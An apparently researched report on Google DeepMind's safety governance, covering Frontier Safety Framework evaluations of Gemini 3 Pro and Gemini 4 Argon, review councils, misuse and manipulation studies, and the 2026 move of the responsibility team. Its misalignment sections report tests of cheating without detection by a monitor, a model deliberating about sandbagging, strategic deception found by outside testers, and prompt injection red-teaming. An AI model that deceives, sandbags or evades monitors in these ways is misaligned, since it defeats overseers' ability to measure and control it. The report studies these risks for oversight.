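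The addition extended the framework to cases where the model itself is the attacker. Safeguards against misuse are directed at users and thieves, so Google has to find them adequate only before it releases a model outside the company. A misaligned model could do harm without any outside user, so version 3.1 also requires a review before high-risk uses inside Google, such as letting a model automate AI research or build security infrastructure. This gives the people who assess misalignment a formal part in decisions about Google's own use of AI, which customers may never see. The requirement for adequate deployment safeguards does not extend to further development, so it would not by itself stop Google from continuing to train a misaligned model.

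Google mostly tests whether a model could get away with sabotage, not whether it is inclined to try. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues argued that a model is unlikely to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, whatever its goals, unless it has two abilities. The first is at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it can discover and use facts about its own setting. The second is being as good as the best humans at avoiding oversight.

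Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks its work and penalizes violations, so the model scores best by working out when it can cheat without being penalized. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits the length of the model's answers, and the model has to notice this and change the setting to finish its task.

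According to Google, outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that such deception might occasionally affect users of AI agents, but they thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

This reasoning is sound only if the tests measure the model's real ability, and they would not if the model recognized a test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain and found no examples. But staff who read transcripts from the ML R&D and misalignment tests found several in which Gemini 3 Pro seemed to know that its surroundings were artificial. In one stealth test, the model considered whether to "sandbag" by giving up its secret goal, then decided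 to keep pursuing it.

These checks depend partly on the model's written reasoning. Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. Readable reasoning could still leave something out, but Google argues that its training gave the model little incentive to write reasoning that looks innocent but has a hidden meaning. With minor exceptions, the reasoning affected the rewards only through a penalty on its length.

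Version 3.1 changed the status of these tests. Version 3.0 had a CCL called "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", for a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Version 3.1 uses almost the same words to define a TCL, a lower category that does not require a safety case. But the old CCL was exploratory and had no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, whereas the new TCL has them. The old "Level 2", for a model that could undermine control even when people monitored its reasoning, has no direct counterpart in version 3.1. Severe misalignment now falls under the ML R&D CCLs.

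An assessment under the new TCL can consider a model's tendencies, its abilities and Google's defences against it. These roughly correspond to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team's (ASAT) work on alignment evaluations, frontier safety and agent control, respectively. The FSF therefore needs results from alignment researchers as well as frontier safety staff.

### The Gemini 3 Pro results and the people behind them

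Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach a CCL in any domain. The report credits few groups by name, and most attributions in the table come from Shah and Farquhar.

| Domain | Main result | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and sometimes usable information, but too little detail or novelty; below the alert threshold | Google staff and outside specialists |
| Cyber | 11 of 12 hard challenges and 0 of 13 full attacks; above the alert threshold | A partner team devised the framework; an outside company helped build the challenges |
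| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than written arguments on most measures, with no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro; below the alert threshold | A partner team |
| ML R&D | Well below the alert threshold | Google staff, using a benchmark from outside Google |
| Misalignment | 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests | ASAT devised the tests |

ASAT's research was therefore most prominent in misalignment, while partner teams supplied the methods for two of the three misuse domains. Outside testers also worked separately in every domain. Google DeepMind's Cybersecurity team reviewed the outside testers' cyber results and found them consistent with Google's own.

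Google combined several kinds of evidence on CBRN risk because each is weak alone. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that an attacker would need, but that knowledge would not be enough for an attack. Experts therefore also played attackers and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web. The model mostly saved them time. Outside testers found that people with technical training might save time too, while less trained people gained little and sometimes did worse.

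These tests don't show whether someone could carry out the work in a laboratory, so Google also looked at early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. Novices in the trial attempted laboratory tasks with help from either AI models or the internet alone. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

The ML R&D benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven research tasks that take people several hours each. Google left out two that need internet access and gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 attempts of up to two hours at each of the other five. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Google reasoned that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI research much. However, a high score would not show that a model could do the rest of a researcher's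 job.

Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. It was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complicated, multi-step sabotage.

Some of this testing used a similar, earlier version of the model instead of the one Google released. The outside testers used the earlier version, as did Google's staff for the stealth tests and the full set of CBRN tests. Google then checked that the released version was not materially more capable and ran some extra CBRN tests on it.

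### Safeguards and misuse probes

Google added safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro against cyber and CBRN misuse. They are meant to block answers that would give concrete help with an attack, while allowing textbook knowledge and most educational or defensive work, such as analysing a publicly known software flaw. Teams inside and outside Google regularly try to get past these safeguards.

Google's defences include misuse probes, small classifiers of the kind that the interpretability team compared with sparse autoencoders. A probe uses numbers that Gemini has already computed while processing a request, so running it takes much less computation than running a second language model that reads the whole conversation.

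The interpretability team helped put probes into production. Shah and Farquhar describe this as a complex change because it affected many parts of the systems that run Gemini. The near-perfect score in the autoencoder study came from a small open model and a prepared set of examples, so it does not show how well probes work in Gemini.

Shah and Farquhar give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the probes in Gemini. The false-alarm rate matters a lot when nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one. A developer would therefore need a further check before refusing an answer or closing an account.

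### The report on Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on September 30, 2026 and said it would be available soon. Google first gave the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that these defenders had access without the usual guardrails. The FSF allows small, low-risk releases before a full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. On October 13, Google published a blog post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

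Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also came out in October. It is more than 90 pages long, compared with 25 for the Gemini 3 Pro report, and gives misalignment much more space. The earlier report treated misalignment as an exploratory topic, in a few pages near the end. The Argon report has a long part on "loss of control", which covers the relevant capability levels, Google's use of AI in its own research, and an assessment of the model's alignment. This assessment covers cheating and cases in which the model goes beyond its instructions, so it examines the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

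Google reported no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. Version 3.1 of the framework allows this kind of evidence, which goes beyond benchmarks like RE-Bench, because Google does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is a good guide to what its models make possible.

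The finding bears directly on one of the CCLs, which a model reaches once its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Google can measure such an acceleration only after it has begun, when the company may have little time to strengthen its security. The alert threshold is supposed to provide earlier warning, so where Google sets it matters more in this domain than in the others.

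Four weeks after Google announced Argon, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced what the company called its strongest model yet, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Under the FSF, two releases count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A new model needs a full assessment before release, whereas a new version of an existing model may need only the quicker checks. The faster Google releases models, the more important it is that those checks detect significant changes.

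### Commitments, timing and outside checks

Soon after Google published the first FSF, critics pointed out that it contained no firm commitments. The safety team agreed, but replied that the science was at an early stage, that practices would have to change, and that what mattered was whether the work got done. As evidence that it was doing the work, the team cited its tests of Gemini 1.5, which it thought were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

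That reply was fair about testing but did not address what Google would do if a model failed. Version 3.1 is firmer on this point, allowing public release of a model that has reached a CCL only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Other parts are still loose. Google only "aims" to share relevant information with governments if such a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, so its release did not test whether Google would delay a valuable product.

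The timing of the reports caused a sharper dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke public promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in a version dated May 9, stated that the company would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Until then, the shorter model card would provide the essential information.

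Google may well have tested the model before releasing it, even though the full report came late. But the policy tied the report's timing to the product's label. People were already using the preview, so any danger from misuse had already begun, and outsiders had no full report to judge it by. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the framework report in the same month as the model, but version 3.1 of the framework sets no deadline for these reports.

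Readers of the reports also have to rely on Google's summary of work by other organizations. Google writes that its outside testers are independent and use their own methods, but the Gemini 3 Pro report does not name most of them. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog objected that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model comes out, even if their full reports took longer. Google could name the testers with little trouble, although some may have their own reasons for staying anonymous.

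Comparisons between companies depend on the same disclosures. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, listed five of Google's stealth tests and seven of its situational awareness tests, and noted that a technical paper gave the details. It listed no comparable tests for some other developers. A company can do well in such a comparison by testing and publishing more, which is useful, but the number of tests does not show whether they would detect a dangerous model.

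It is also unclear who makes the final decision on a release. Google wrote that it had approved the launch of Gemini 3 Pro through its "internal decision making processes", and version 3.1 of the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. Neither document names the body that can stop a release.

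## Responsibility reviews and research on present-day harms

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models for release, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google's pre-launch checks also cover harms that the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) leaves out, such as sexual content, bad medical information and risks to children. The responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, did much of the lab's assessment of these present-day harms. Google moved the team into its global affairs organization in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

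### The review councils

King and Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams doing the work, according to *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated page on the lab's website. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes the council as a panel of senior experts from the lab.

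None of these accounts explains who refers projects to the council or which projects require its review. The TNW article from 2023 does not name the review committee that Ibrahim described, but the committee may have been the RSC, since the lab calls the RSC "longstanding".

The council can also ask for new research. Reviews of early models that handled images and video as well as text showed that the lab needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias in these formats. Researchers then adopted some existing tests and developed others. In one kind of test, they show a model a photograph of a person and ask what level of education the person has. A photograph usually can't show this, so a confident answer suggests that the model is relying on a stereotype. Before the first Gemini release, council members met to learn about the safety tests so that they could interpret the results.

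The AGI Safety Council (ASC), under Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Dragan and colleagues wrote that it analyses these risks, recommends safety measures, and works closely with the RSC to evaluate AGI research against the AI Principles. They did not explain whether an AGI project needs both councils' approval, or what happens if they disagree.

| Body | Leaders or members | Stated role |
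|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Chaired by Ibrahim and King | Evaluates projects against the AI Principles and advises teams |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Legg | Analyses extreme risks and recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not given | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI |

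Of the four, only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve anything. Google mentions neither the RSC nor the ASC in its 2026 description of governance forums. The two councils may advise the Launch Review forum, or they may have become less important since 2024.

King has spoken publicly about severe risks as well as everyday ones. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) quotes her as saying that Google "would not be launching" a model that reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards. She said no model had yet reached one, so the promise remains untested.

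### The AlphaFold reviews

The best-documented reviews concern AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Biologists can use its predictions to study diseases and develop drugs, but the lab had to consider whether the predictions would also help someone make a biological weapon.

Before the merger, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts, in fields from biosecurity to human rights, about releasing AlphaFold's predictions. It had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions but kept them on the experts' recommendation. According to TNW, low confidence turned out to be useful because it often indicates a protein with no fixed structure. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) presented the release as an example of DeepMind's principles in practice.

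The review of AlphaFold 3, which the lab released in May 2024, had more stages. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes them:

1. During development, the lab consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as DNA synthesis, virology and national security.
2. Staff and outside experts listed the model's possible risks and benefits and considered how likely and how large each one was. They based this on what the model could actually do and compared it with other biology tools and databases.
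3. A council of senior internal experts in responsibility and safety reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback.
4. After the release, the lab monitored how people were using the model.

The council in the third step was probably the RSC, though Google does not name it. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) concluded that the model was safe to release because it did not materially increase risk compared with the best similar tools already available.

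That comparison is a sensible way to judge one release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally useful one. It works less well for a long series of releases, because each new tool becomes part of the standard for judging the next. Many small increases in risk could add up without reviewers finding a material increase in any single release.

The two AlphaFold cases also show how hard it is to measure the council's own influence. The one change that the lab describes in detail came from outside experts, and it led DeepMind to release more. Google says that the council gave feedback on AlphaFold 3 but does not describe the feedback or any resulting change.

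### A revision of the AI Principles

In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles, the standard that the RSC applies. The revision removed the 2018 list of applications that Google would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google described the revised principles as centred on bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative partnership. It wrote that their core is the pursuit of AI work whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

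Weighing benefits against risks gives reviewers more to argue about than a list of banned uses does, because they have to estimate both. With a list, they can reject a weapons project without estimating its benefits. The people proposing a project usually know most about its benefits.

Google DeepMind's own Operating Principles ruled out work on autonomous weapons in 2023, TNW reported. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, a September 2024 slide deck by Alexandra Belias, still mentioned the lab's pledges against the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons. The lab's web page on responsibility describes the two councils in almost the same words as the slides but omits the pledges. This is weak evidence of a change, because the lab may just have shortened the text. But outsiders can no longer tell from the page whether the RSC would treat an autonomous weapons project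 as forbidden or as a matter of judgement.

### Missing votes, refusals and delays

The public descriptions of the review bodies give their purpose and name some of their leaders. They do not record whether members vote or how they voted, and they do not list projects that a council refused or launches that it delayed.

The published examples are therefore a selection. In each, a review led to more research or to a release, outcomes that a company can comfortably describe. Google has sometimes disclosed decisions to withhold a system, as in 2022, when it reported that it was holding back its image generator, Imagen. The lab's descriptions of the RSC and the ASC include no similar case.

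Even a full list of refusals would be hard to interpret. If researchers know what the council will accept, they may drop doubtful projects before review, so even a strict council might refuse few. A more useful record would show how many projects each council reviewed, how many it asked to change, and how often the teams made the changes.

### Testing models and studying their users

The responsibility team's daily work involved more testing of models than passing judgement on them. Weidinger and colleagues describe two kinds of test that the lab's safety and responsibility staff ran on the first Gemini models. Development evaluations gave the people building a model regular feedback on unfinished versions. Assurance evaluations came before a decision on release and used prompts that the developers had not seen. Assurance evaluations are necessary because developers who know a test can raise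 the model's score on it without making the model much safer.

The lab's rules for Gemini Ultra covered child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment, among other areas. Staff paid particular attention to medicine, employment and current affairs because experience with earlier models suggested that people would ask about them. Some human testers changed their approach in response to the model's answers, which let them find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss.

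The harm from a chatbot's false answer depends partly on whether the user believes it, and some groups of users may be more likely to do so than others. Testing a model by itself does not measure this, so the lab's researchers also ran experiments on how people respond to chatbots. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervises this kind of research.

Other work was closer to philosophy and social science. King and Allan Dafoe, then one of the leaders of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), were among the co-authors of a long 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants that act for their users. The holistic evaluation paper also spanned responsibility and AGI safety work. Sixteen of its 19 authors were at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar from the AGI safety side, and three were at Google Research. Author lists usually name an employer and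 not a team, so linking a study to King's staff often requires inference.

### What people did with generative AI

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined how people were misusing AI systems that produce text, images, audio and video. The study was a joint project between Google DeepMind and other parts of Google. Marchal, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac were at Google DeepMind, two other authors worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, and one worked at Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Gabriel and Isaac also co-wrote the holistic evaluation paper, so the lab's responsibility teams probably contributed.

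The researchers used their own searches and software that monitors news and social media to collect media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. They classified the methods people used and, where they could, their goals. They counted only deliberate misuse and excluded errors such as invented facts.

| Goal | Share | Example |
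|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 27% | Fake recordings of politicians |
| Making money | 21% | Mass-produced books and articles; paid services that "undress" people in photographs |
| Fraud | 18% | A video call with faked colleagues, after which an employee transferred $25 million |
| Research | 15% | Experts testing systems for weaknesses |
| Harassment | 6% | Fake nude images of school pupils |
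| Gaining attention | 4% | Recreated voices of people killed in school shootings |

These figures are shares of 249 recorded uses of a method, though the paper describes them as shares of cases. The two differ because one case could involve several methods.

Nearly nine in ten cases of misuse involved people using ordinary features of AI systems rather than attacking the systems. Impersonating a real person was the most common method. Excluding attacks carried out for research, Marchal and colleagues found only two cases in which someone had compromised a system, one of them to stop AI companies from using copyrighted art. Most misuse needed little technical skill, and some of it may not have broken any company's rules. In Philadelphia, for example, consultants for a sheriff's campaign used AI to invent favourable news stories.

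Stronger defences against hackers would let a developer prevent only a small part of the misuse that people can already see. A phishing scam works because the victim trusts a familiar voice, and the model that produced the voice may have worked as designed. Marchal and colleagues therefore also recommended measures aimed at the public, such as teaching people in advance to recognize manipulation.

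Journalists report what they can find and what interests readers, so their coverage favors cases such as deepfakes of politicians and may miss competent covert operations. The percentages therefore describe reported misuse and don't measure how common each kind is.

### Whether Gemini can manipulate people

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas persuasion can also work by giving people good evidence.

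The experiments covered public policy, investment and health. In the policy experiments, participants first rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and Gemini had secret instructions to move them toward one side. In one version of these instructions, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

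Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. They could also sign a petition and give up part of a small bonus ($3 in the American version) to support a campaign group. At the end, the researchers told them that the group did not exist. In the other experiments, participants chose between fictional investment funds or between fictional food supplements.

In the policy experiments, a second language model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked Gemini to be manipulative, and in 8.8% when they had not.

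More manipulation did not reliably produce more change. The study measured whether people strengthened a belief, reversed it, agreed to take some action, or committed money. Gemini did better than the cards on three of these four measures in both policy and investment. In policy, the version that used more manipulative tactics did no better than the other. In health, Gemini had little advantage, and without instructions to manipulate it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing beliefs.

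Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These correlations come from one set of experiments, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. They also corrected the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

Another weakness of the comparison with cards is that people can ask questions in a conversation. This may have helped them understand the investment task, so some of Gemini's advantage could have come from honest explanation. The health cards, which looked like comments from a focus group, may also have been unusually convincing. The study shows that Gemini could change what people believed and did in an experiment, but not how much of that change came from manipulation.

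Results also varied by location, and those from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a chatbot only on Americans could therefore misjudge how it affects people elsewhere.

Eleven of the twelve authors gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Shah and Farquhar credit the study to a "partner team", so ASAT was not its main source. Laura Weidinger and Will Hawkins worked on both this study and the holistic evaluation paper, so the study most likely came from the lab's responsibility researchers. Google also used the experiments for the manipulation results in its FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro.

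### Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment

The Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment teams also worked on the behaviour of current models, but they and ASAT were part of Anca Dragan's organization rather than the responsibility team.

Gemini Safety's main task was to change how Gemini behaves. Google describes the methods without crediting a team. Developers use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model follow the company's content policies. They also put filters around the model to catch harmful material that training has not prevented.

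Google has trained AI agents for automated red teaming, which looks for weaknesses in other AI systems. These include vulnerability to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. For the version of Gemini that operates the Chrome browser, security researchers wrote a first set of attacks and language models produced variations on them. This method covers far more attacks than people could write by hand, but the variations may be too similar to the originals to reveal a new kind of weakness. Google therefore also uses human testers, whose Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

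Gemini Safety and the responsibility team could thus work on the same harm. For example, Gemini Safety trained Gemini to avoid hate speech, and the responsibility team helped to check whether it did. Separating the two jobs means that the people who trained the model are not the only ones judging the result. Hiding test questions from developers has the same advantage.

Voices of All in Alignment dealt with disagreement over what a good answer is. Suppose most people rating a model's answers consider a joke about religion harmless and a minority find it insulting. If developers train the model on the majority view, it will learn to ignore the minority. Weidinger and colleagues describe a related difficulty in testing: researchers cannot simply translate English prompts into other languages, because many harms take different forms in different cultures.

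Much less is public about this group than about Gemini Safety. The AGI safety team's 2024 description gives the group's aim but no results, and it doesn't show how the group chose between conflicting viewpoints, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### One range of harms or two

Researchers who study bias and those who study biological weapons often belong to different communities. Weidinger and colleagues argued that the lab should not keep them apart. In their experience, testing for established and emerging harms was "largely a shared enterprise". Both kinds of testing need valid measurements, secure ways to run many tests, outside experts, and senior people who will act on the results. A lab that sets all this up twice wastes effort, and each group may repeat mistakes the other has already learned to avoid.

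The manipulation study supports their argument. Researchers with experience of social harms designed experiments with ordinary users, and Google then used the results to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro was approaching a threshold for severe harm. Dragan and colleagues also wrote that research on present-day harms helps the lab understand severe ones. People already use chatbots to spread false information on a small scale, and a much more persuasive system might let them do it on a large scale.

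The 2025 strategy paper argued that precautions against severe harms can't wait until those harms are observed, so work on them can't rely on past incidents the way work on present-day harms can. Weidinger and colleagues recommend identifying risks through both foresight and monitoring of real incidents, but monitoring is of little use for harms that have never happened. In the study of reported misuse, cyberattacks accounted for 3 of the 249 recorded uses, and biological weapons did not appear among the goals. A lab that set its priorities from such a list would work mainly on faked voices and images, which would be reasonable for present-day harms but could leave it unprepared for a rare disaster.

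Experiments have a similar limit. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small changes in belief and small amounts of money as signs of a larger risk. The results may not carry over to larger losses, since a person who gives up part of a $3 bonus might behave differently with their savings. For biological weapons, even a small version of the harm is unacceptable, so researchers must use substitute tests.

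Researchers testing for present-day harms, such as biased answers, usually assume that the model is not trying to pass the test. A misaligned model, however, might behave well because it has recognized the test. Detecting this takes skills closer to those used in ASAT's work than to those used in surveying users.

The case for sharing is therefore strongest for tools, testers and review procedures, and weakest for the evidence that justifies a precaution. The lab compromised between the two views by having one council for responsibility in general and another for extreme risks, and asking them to work closely together. This relies on regular contact between the people involved, which is easier to maintain when they work in the same organization.

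## The 2026 transfer of the responsibility team out of DeepMind

In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move the responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DeepMind had changed leaders three weeks earlier. Google announced that change publicly, but most of what outsiders know about the transfer comes from staff and internal documents.

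### The change of leadership on August 5 and 6

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff on August 5 that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai and responsible for Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Jeff Dean left to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer, with Google as a founding investor.

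Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai wanted to speed up work on the models while Hassabis concentrated on the future of AGI and science. Neither mentioned the responsibility team or said who would oversee safety.

The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu spoke at a meeting of the whole lab, which Cai (2026) described for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Three sources said the two men promised that day-to-day work would stay the same. Two said the men also announced that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind and join Google's corporate structure. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

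Cai did not name the teams. The responsibility team was probably one of them, given the timing and the destination, but "nontechnical" is an odd description of people who test models for biological and chemical risks. The executives may have meant the team's ethicists and social scientists, or Google may have added the team to the list later.

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quoted three anonymous DeepMind engineers who thought the new leadership meant the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. That assurance does not cover a team that Google moves out of the lab.

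The change in August was also smaller than the new titles suggest. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, and two said Hassabis had handed most of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would now have the final say on the lab's major decisions. The executive most directly responsible for delivering Gemini therefore no longer had a lab chief executive above him.

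### What the Journal found out about the transfer

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email announcing the transfer, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit* (Drecksler, 2026). *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from Blueprint for Free Speech, reports that the newspaper also saw discussions on an internal message board. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

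These accounts agree that the team had about 90 members and was moving to global affairs. The first two summarize the Journal's report, and the third probably does too, so they don't independently confirm these details. The email is strong evidence for both, because managers had little reason to misstate them to the people they were moving. Google also effectively confirmed the move by defending it when the Journal asked about it.

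The Journal also reported that the responsibility team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, in addition to studying how chatbots affect their users. The team therefore contributed to assessments under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro did not name the staff who had tested that model for CBRN risks.

It is less clear how much of the CBRN work belonged to the team. Drecksler wrote that the unit "runs" the testing, while Blueprint for Free Speech listed it among the team's responsibilities. If the team ran all of it, Google was moving the testing for one of the framework's four risk domains out of the lab that builds the models, but some of that expertise would stay if other groups shared the work.

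The evidence on who stayed is even weaker. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary on an obscure website, lists safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security as remaining in DeepMind. "Model behaviour" could describe Anca Dragan's organization, which included the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) and Gemini Safety, but the summary names neither team. Dragan co-wrote Google's October post on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, so she was still working on the safety of new models after the planned transfer date.

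If ASAT stayed, the people who advise executives on the FSF and some of the people who run its tests now work in different divisions. This may not be a serious problem, since ASAT was already sharing such work with teams across Google.

Google had kept ethics staff in its global affairs division before. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* noted that the Responsible Innovation group belonged to that division's compliance office.

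### The staff's objections and Google's reply

Some members of the team told managers that the move would make their research less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini developers were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that they feared they might not know which research questions to ask with less visibility. DIGITIMES also mentioned a concern that the team would be less able to find cybersecurity threats in new models.

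Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's wording suggests that every such request failed, whereas Drecksler's suggests only that some did. Neither gives a number. Google may have refused because the research teams had no vacancies, or because managers feared that the responsibility team would fall apart if its most technical members could opt out. Still, a request to change jobs is better evidence of real concern than a complaint on a message board, because the person making it accepts some inconvenience and risk.

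Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". According to Daily News, the team would also keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources. That would matter because large evaluations involve running a model many thousands of times. The access would let the team run the tests it has thought of, but would not help it find out what the developers plan to add to the next model.

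Google's statement, as reported, did not address the objection about access to developers or the refused requests. It is also in tension with Google's explanation for the opposite move in April 2024. Pichai then wanted the Responsible AI teams near the model builders, as part of changing how they worked "at crucial points in the development cycle", whereas in 2026 Google wanted its responsibility teams near one another. The company might have good reasons for the change. For example, safety problems increasingly involve products, and responsibility staff scattered across a large company may duplicate each other's work. But Google did not say that closeness to the developers had stopped being useful, and its 2024 argument is much the same as the staff's argument against leaving.

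The leaked material shows that some of the 90 people on the team objected, and why, but not how many. People who are content with a reorganization rarely post about it or call a reporter, so the objectors could have been anywhere from a few people to nearly everyone.

Relations between the lab's staff and the company were already bad. In April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, Nolan reported. In May, a group of London staff began campaigning for a union. Staff who no longer trusted the company's assurances about weapons had little reason to trust those about a reorganization, and may have been quicker to see it as a threat, though their concern could still be justified.

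The sources' anonymity makes their objections harder to weigh, since readers cannot tell whether a source ran the CBRN tests or did work that hardly depended on Gemini's developers. But staff had reason to be careful. *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) reported in November that Google changed its position on silencing former employees after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned that autumn. The Journal's sources had spoken more than two months earlier.

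### Independence from whom?

Evaluators inside an AI lab work for people who want to release the model, and the pressure to release was strong at DeepMind in the summer of 2026. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but had not released it by August. One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources. A responsibility team that wanted another month for tests would have had to request it within an organization whose new leader had orders to speed up.

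In global affairs, the team's managers have no Gemini deadline to meet. A dispute between the team and the developers over a release would also be between two divisions of Google, so the lab would find it harder to settle quietly. This is the strongest argument for the transfer, and staff do not answer it in their reported objections. Many companies keep their auditors outside the departments they audit for the same reason.

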